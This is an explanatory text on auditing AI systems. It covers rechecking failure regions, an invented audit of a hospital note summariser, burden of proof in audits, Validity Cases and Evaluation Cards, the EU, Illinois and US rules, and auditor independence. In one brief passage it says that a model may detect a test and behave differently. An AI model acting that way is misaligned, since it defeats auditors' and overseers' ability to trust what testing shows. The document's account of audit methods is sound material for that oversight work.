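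Testers should therefore recheck a region, and repeat some of the general search, whenever the model, prompt, tools or answer format changes. They should also recheck periodically when nothing has visibly changed. Williams and colleagues found in OpenAI's data that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because the company adjusted its standing instructions.

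Each recheck needs new cases drawn from within the region's written boundary. The old cases may have entered the new model's training data, or its developers may have used them to fix the fault, so a good score on them may not extend to the rest of the region.

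## What an audit records and who must prove what

A tester's record of a failure region describes one weakness of one model version. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool also needs to know how the company trained it, how it was tested, and which uses the evidence supports. An audit examines a system, its training and its test evidence together so that other people can rely on a claim or contest it.

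### A record for one claim

Suppose a company sells a tool that summarises hospital patients' notes and advertises it as "safe for clinical use". A summary can be fluent, contain no invented facts and still mislead a doctor. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the examples of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy", and a summary that leaves out a test whose result is still pending. It also cites C. Y. K. Williams and others, who evaluated GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and found clinically relevant omissions in 47% and hallucinations in 42%, although the average potential harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model, but frequent errors with low average harm are a reason to define what makes an error serious before counting serious errors.

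In this invented audit, a serious error is one that omits or changes an allergy, a current medicine or a pending test in a way that could affect treatment.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as sold | "Safe for clinical use" |
| Claim tested | For adult patients at this hospital, version 2.3 makes a serious error in under 2% of summaries, and in under 5% for any describable group that makes up at least 5% of patients. |
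| Objective | After general pre-training, the company fine-tuned the model on 40,000 sets of notes with doctors' own summaries, then rewarded the summaries that doctors preferred. Known gap: those doctors didn't see the notes, so they couldn't penalise omissions. |
| Protocol | 600 patients from 2026, drawn at random. One summary each, with the settings customers get. Two clinicians compare each summary with the full notes. |
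| Overall result | 5 serious errors in 600 summaries (0.8%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.9%) |
| Failure region found | Patients with a pending test, who make up 8% of the sample. On fresh cases, 20 serious errors in 200 (10%, interval 6% to 15%). |
| Suspicion checked and dropped | Very long notes, which did badly in the company's own trial. On fresh cases, 1 serious error in 200. |
| Still open | Children, notes in other languages, and whether the reward caused the omissions |
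| Conclusion allowed | Doctors at this hospital may use version 2.3 to draft summaries for adults, if separate software copies pending tests straight from the laboratory system. The evidence doesn't support "safe for clinical use". |

The tool meets the overall limit, so an audit that reported only the average would have passed it. The auditor looked at pending tests because of the entry on the objective. If the doctors who chose between summaries never saw the notes, they might have preferred a summary that dropped an unresolved question because it looked tidier. Four of the five errors in the random sample involved patients with a pending test, which was enough to justify testing 200 new cases.

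The result fits the suspicion about the reward, but confirming it would require training a second copy with raters who could read the notes. The hospital can restrict the tool without waiting for this experiment, although the company will probably want its results before trying to repair the fault.

The laboratory software is also an untested addition. The 600 summaries are evidence about the tool without it, so the hospital should test the whole arrangement on new patients before relying on the software.

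### Presumption and burden of proof

An auditor with too little evidence still has to report something, and what the auditor reports depends on where the law puts the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make this precise by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. Let $f$ be the system and $g(f)$ the amount by which it exceeds some limit, so that it complies when $g(f) \leq 0$. An auditor who presumes compliance tests

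$$H_0: g(f) \leq 0 \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: g(f) > 0.$$

The null hypothesis $H_0$ works like a legal presumption. If $H_0$ is that the system complies, the auditor reports compliance unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, so the burden of proof falls on the auditor or the regulator. If $H_0$ is instead that the system breaks the rule, the company has to supply evidence that it doesn't. The auditor also has to set a tolerance, meaning the acceptable rate of false alarms, and state what the test assumes about where the data come from.

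Cen and Alur apply this to New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. Employers in the city may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, normally from records of its past use. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant", but they don't specify a null hypothesis.

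That omission can decide the result. Suppose the limit is a five-point gap between the shares of men and women selected (an invented figure), and a tool has selected 40 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women. The gap is eight points, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 21. Because the interval includes gaps both below and above the limit, the auditor can't reject either compliance or a violation. The tool therefore passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes a violation.

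With 10,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 6.7 to 9.3 points, and the tool would fail under both presumptions. An employer who is presumed compliant therefore does better by handing over fewer records. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify what period the records must cover.

If the employer must instead prove that its tool is fair, an employer with a fair tool has a reason to disclose more. Suppose the tool selects 40% of men and 39% of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −13 to 15 percentage points, which is too wide to show that the tool is fair. With 10,000 of each, the interval narrows to between −0.4 and 2.4 points, and the employer has met the burden.

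The phrase "statistically significant" causes a further problem, because a test can produce significant evidence against its null hypothesis but never for it. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, and it is true, an auditor who must collect data until the result is significant can finish only when the test wrongly indicates a violation.

Cen and Alur don't recommend one presumption for every case. For a safety claim that a company uses to sell a product, it seems fair to put the burden on the company, which made the claim and controls most of the evidence. Some good products will then fail for lack of data. For example, the summariser's five errors in 600 are just enough to show a rate below 2%, but two in 200 would not have been, because the interval would have reached 3.6%.

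The framework handles one requirement at a time. An auditor who checks many groups needs a correction for false alarms, and one who chooses cases as the results come in needs a method such as an e-process.

### What the auditor needs to see

Stating the hypothesis also settles how much access the auditor needs. The table applies this to the summariser.

| Hypothesis | Access that would test it |
|---|---|
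| The tool makes serious errors for under 5% of patients with a pending test. | Sending notes to the tool and reading its summaries |
| The training data included notes from this hospital. | The training data |
| The company rewarded summaries that doctors chose without seeing the notes. | Records of the training procedure |
| That reward caused the omissions. | Two versions of the model that differ only in the reward |

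Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Training data and training records are not enough to show how a model behaves, because the same data and methods can produce models that differ in accuracy or fairness. Black-box tests examine the finished system, expose few trade secrets and still work after the developer changes the model's design. They are probably sufficient for the New York law, given a realistic set of applicants, because the law covers selection rates and not how the tool produces them.

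Training records help auditors decide what to test. Cen and Alur describe how Facebook, around 2017, gave reactions such as the angry emoji five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the objective in 2017 would have had good reason to check whether it would spread misinformation, but could not have proved that it would.

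Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. A model may detect a test and behave differently, and a company could give the auditor a different version from the one it sells. They list the second problem among those left for future work. The chat-only team's failure in the blind auditing game also suggests that black-box access is weakest for learned objectives.

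### Validity Cases and Evaluation Cards

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording such evidence. One is Mukundan and colleagues' *Validity Case*, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that affects people's lives. It rests on three duties: to substantiate the claim, to limit reliance to what the evidence supports, and to let affected people challenge the result and have it corrected.

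In the Validity Case, Mukundan and colleagues tie the response to the kind of problem found, so an assessor can't use high scores elsewhere to offset a serious weakness. If four parts of the evidence scored 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, the average would be a respectable 7, even if the 1 was for evidence that the tool works in the hospital that wants to buy it.

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it.
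- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin, the institution must get more evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may allow that use only, with monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

An assessor would probably send back the claim "safe for clinical use" under the first rule. The narrower claim about adult patients would fall under the third rule, with its limits built into the software and staff procedures, because a warning only in the technical documents may have little effect. The Validity Case must also name someone with the power to suspend the tool.

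A Validity Case could still miss the summariser's weakness. It requires the institution to explain how it produced the data labels, which might lead an assessor to the doctors who never saw the notes, but none of its questions directly covers what training rewarded. It also requires tests on "relevant groups", but an assessor who doesn't think of patients with pending tests won't ask for that group to be included. Mukundan and colleagues say that the form itself needs testing, including whether different assessors would reach the same decision, and that a completed form provides no assurance by itself.

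*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach, with software that collects published benchmark results and shows readers what is missing from each. The software covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It reports whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It assigns no grades or pass marks.

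Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on output length. 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. In just over half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Reuel and colleagues use the same threshold for every benchmark and ignore sampling error, so some of those differences could be due to chance.

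They also report that the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for. That figure is harder to interpret because much of the information comes from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. It may therefore partly reflect what the software could find rather than what the benchmarks' makers had written.

If the summariser's maker advertised a score on a public medical benchmark, an Evaluation Card could show that nobody else had reproduced it and that the prompt settings were missing. The card would contain nothing about the reward or the hospital's patients, and it would show the weakness on pending tests only if the benchmark reported those cases separately. A benchmark could have a complete card and still be a poor measure of safety, because the software checks whether information is present, not whether the test was good. Evaluation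 Cards are better for comparing many models quickly, while a Validity Case is better for deciding whether to rely on one.

### What laws and agreements require

Annex IV of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring all three parts of the record. It lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare. The documentation must cover what the system is "designed to optimise for", the training data, the test procedures and metrics, signed and dated test reports, and the system's known limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of people. Mukundan and colleagues add that Article 10 of the Act covers assumptions about what the data measure, which is a question of construct validity.

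Annex IV still has gaps. It requires providers to state what a system was designed to optimise, which can differ from what it learned. It also requires them to report *foreseeable* unintended outcomes, so a provider who never searched for unexpected failure regions might have none to report. Providers write the documentation themselves, for regulators rather than the public.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the audit requirement goes significantly further than the laws in California and New York.

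The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, follows it, and meets the other requirements in the same section of the Act. The framework has to describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, but the Act doesn't require it to state what the model was trained to do. The audit covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A summariser that harmed patients one at a time would fall outside the audit, even if a very large company sold it.

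An auditor under the Illinois law might have to examine whether a developer's safety claims are true, as well as whether it followed its procedures, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The national commitments are much vaguer. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, but there is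 no deadline for the auditors to finish.

| Text | Objective | Protocol | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | What the designers meant the system to optimise, and the training data | Test procedures, metrics and signed reports | Known limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Illinois audits | Left out | How the developer assesses dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic risks only |
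| US commitments | No stated requirement | No stated requirement | No stated requirement |
| New York City's hiring law | Left out | Selection rates, normally from past use | Differences by sex and by race or ethnicity |

The standards due in January could fill some of the gaps in the US commitments. Until then, a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything.

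### Who pays, what stays secret and what changes

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, governments, charities, law firms and consultants. It found that the consulting firms' audits mainly served their clients' needs, and that the firms published too little for outsiders to judge the effects. The term "external" can also mislead, because its definition varies. Cen and Alur use it for an auditor whom the company hires, while Birhane and colleagues call the same auditor "internal" because of the contract. By Birhane and colleagues' definition, the outside auditors in the US commitments are internal.

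Illinois prohibits the most obvious conflicts of interest. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to go easy. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the developer, or limit how long one firm may keep the job, as the EU does for audits of very large online platforms. The auditor could also publish the protocol and the results for each case so a rival can check the work.

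Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection, since the training procedure can be a company's most valuable property. Illinois tries to protect trade secrets while still giving the auditor access. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The public gets a redacted report, and the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

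This arrangement lets the auditor see more than the public. Readers of the redacted report have to trust that the missing passages don't undermine the conclusion. Often, though, the important fact isn't very sensitive. For example, the summariser's maker could disclose, without revealing its code, data or prompts, that its raters never saw the notes.

There is also evidence that audits often change little. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that they rarely included demands for concrete reform. Among studies that audited products, models or algorithms, only 14% of abstracts mentioned accountability. The effects of most academic audits were unclear, at least at the time of publication.

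Some audits did have clear effects. *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that classifies faces by sex, led to improvements in the products. The makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used dataset, withdrew it after an audit. In Britain, campaigns and court cases by the legal group Foxglove helped end the use of two algorithms, one that graded school exams and another that sorted visa applications. Birhane and colleagues found the most visible changes where auditors publicly named their target and journalists, activists or regulators took up the findings.

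Their review can't show how often audits work, because it counted effects generously, including media coverage, and had no way to determine what companies would have done anyway. The academic sample also ends in 2022, before most of the laws discussed here took effect. The review does suggest that a finding has more effect when someone outside the company is ready to act on it. A hospital can arrange this before the audit begins by requiring in its contract that the vendor switch off summaries for any patient group in which the auditor confirms a serious error rate above 5%.
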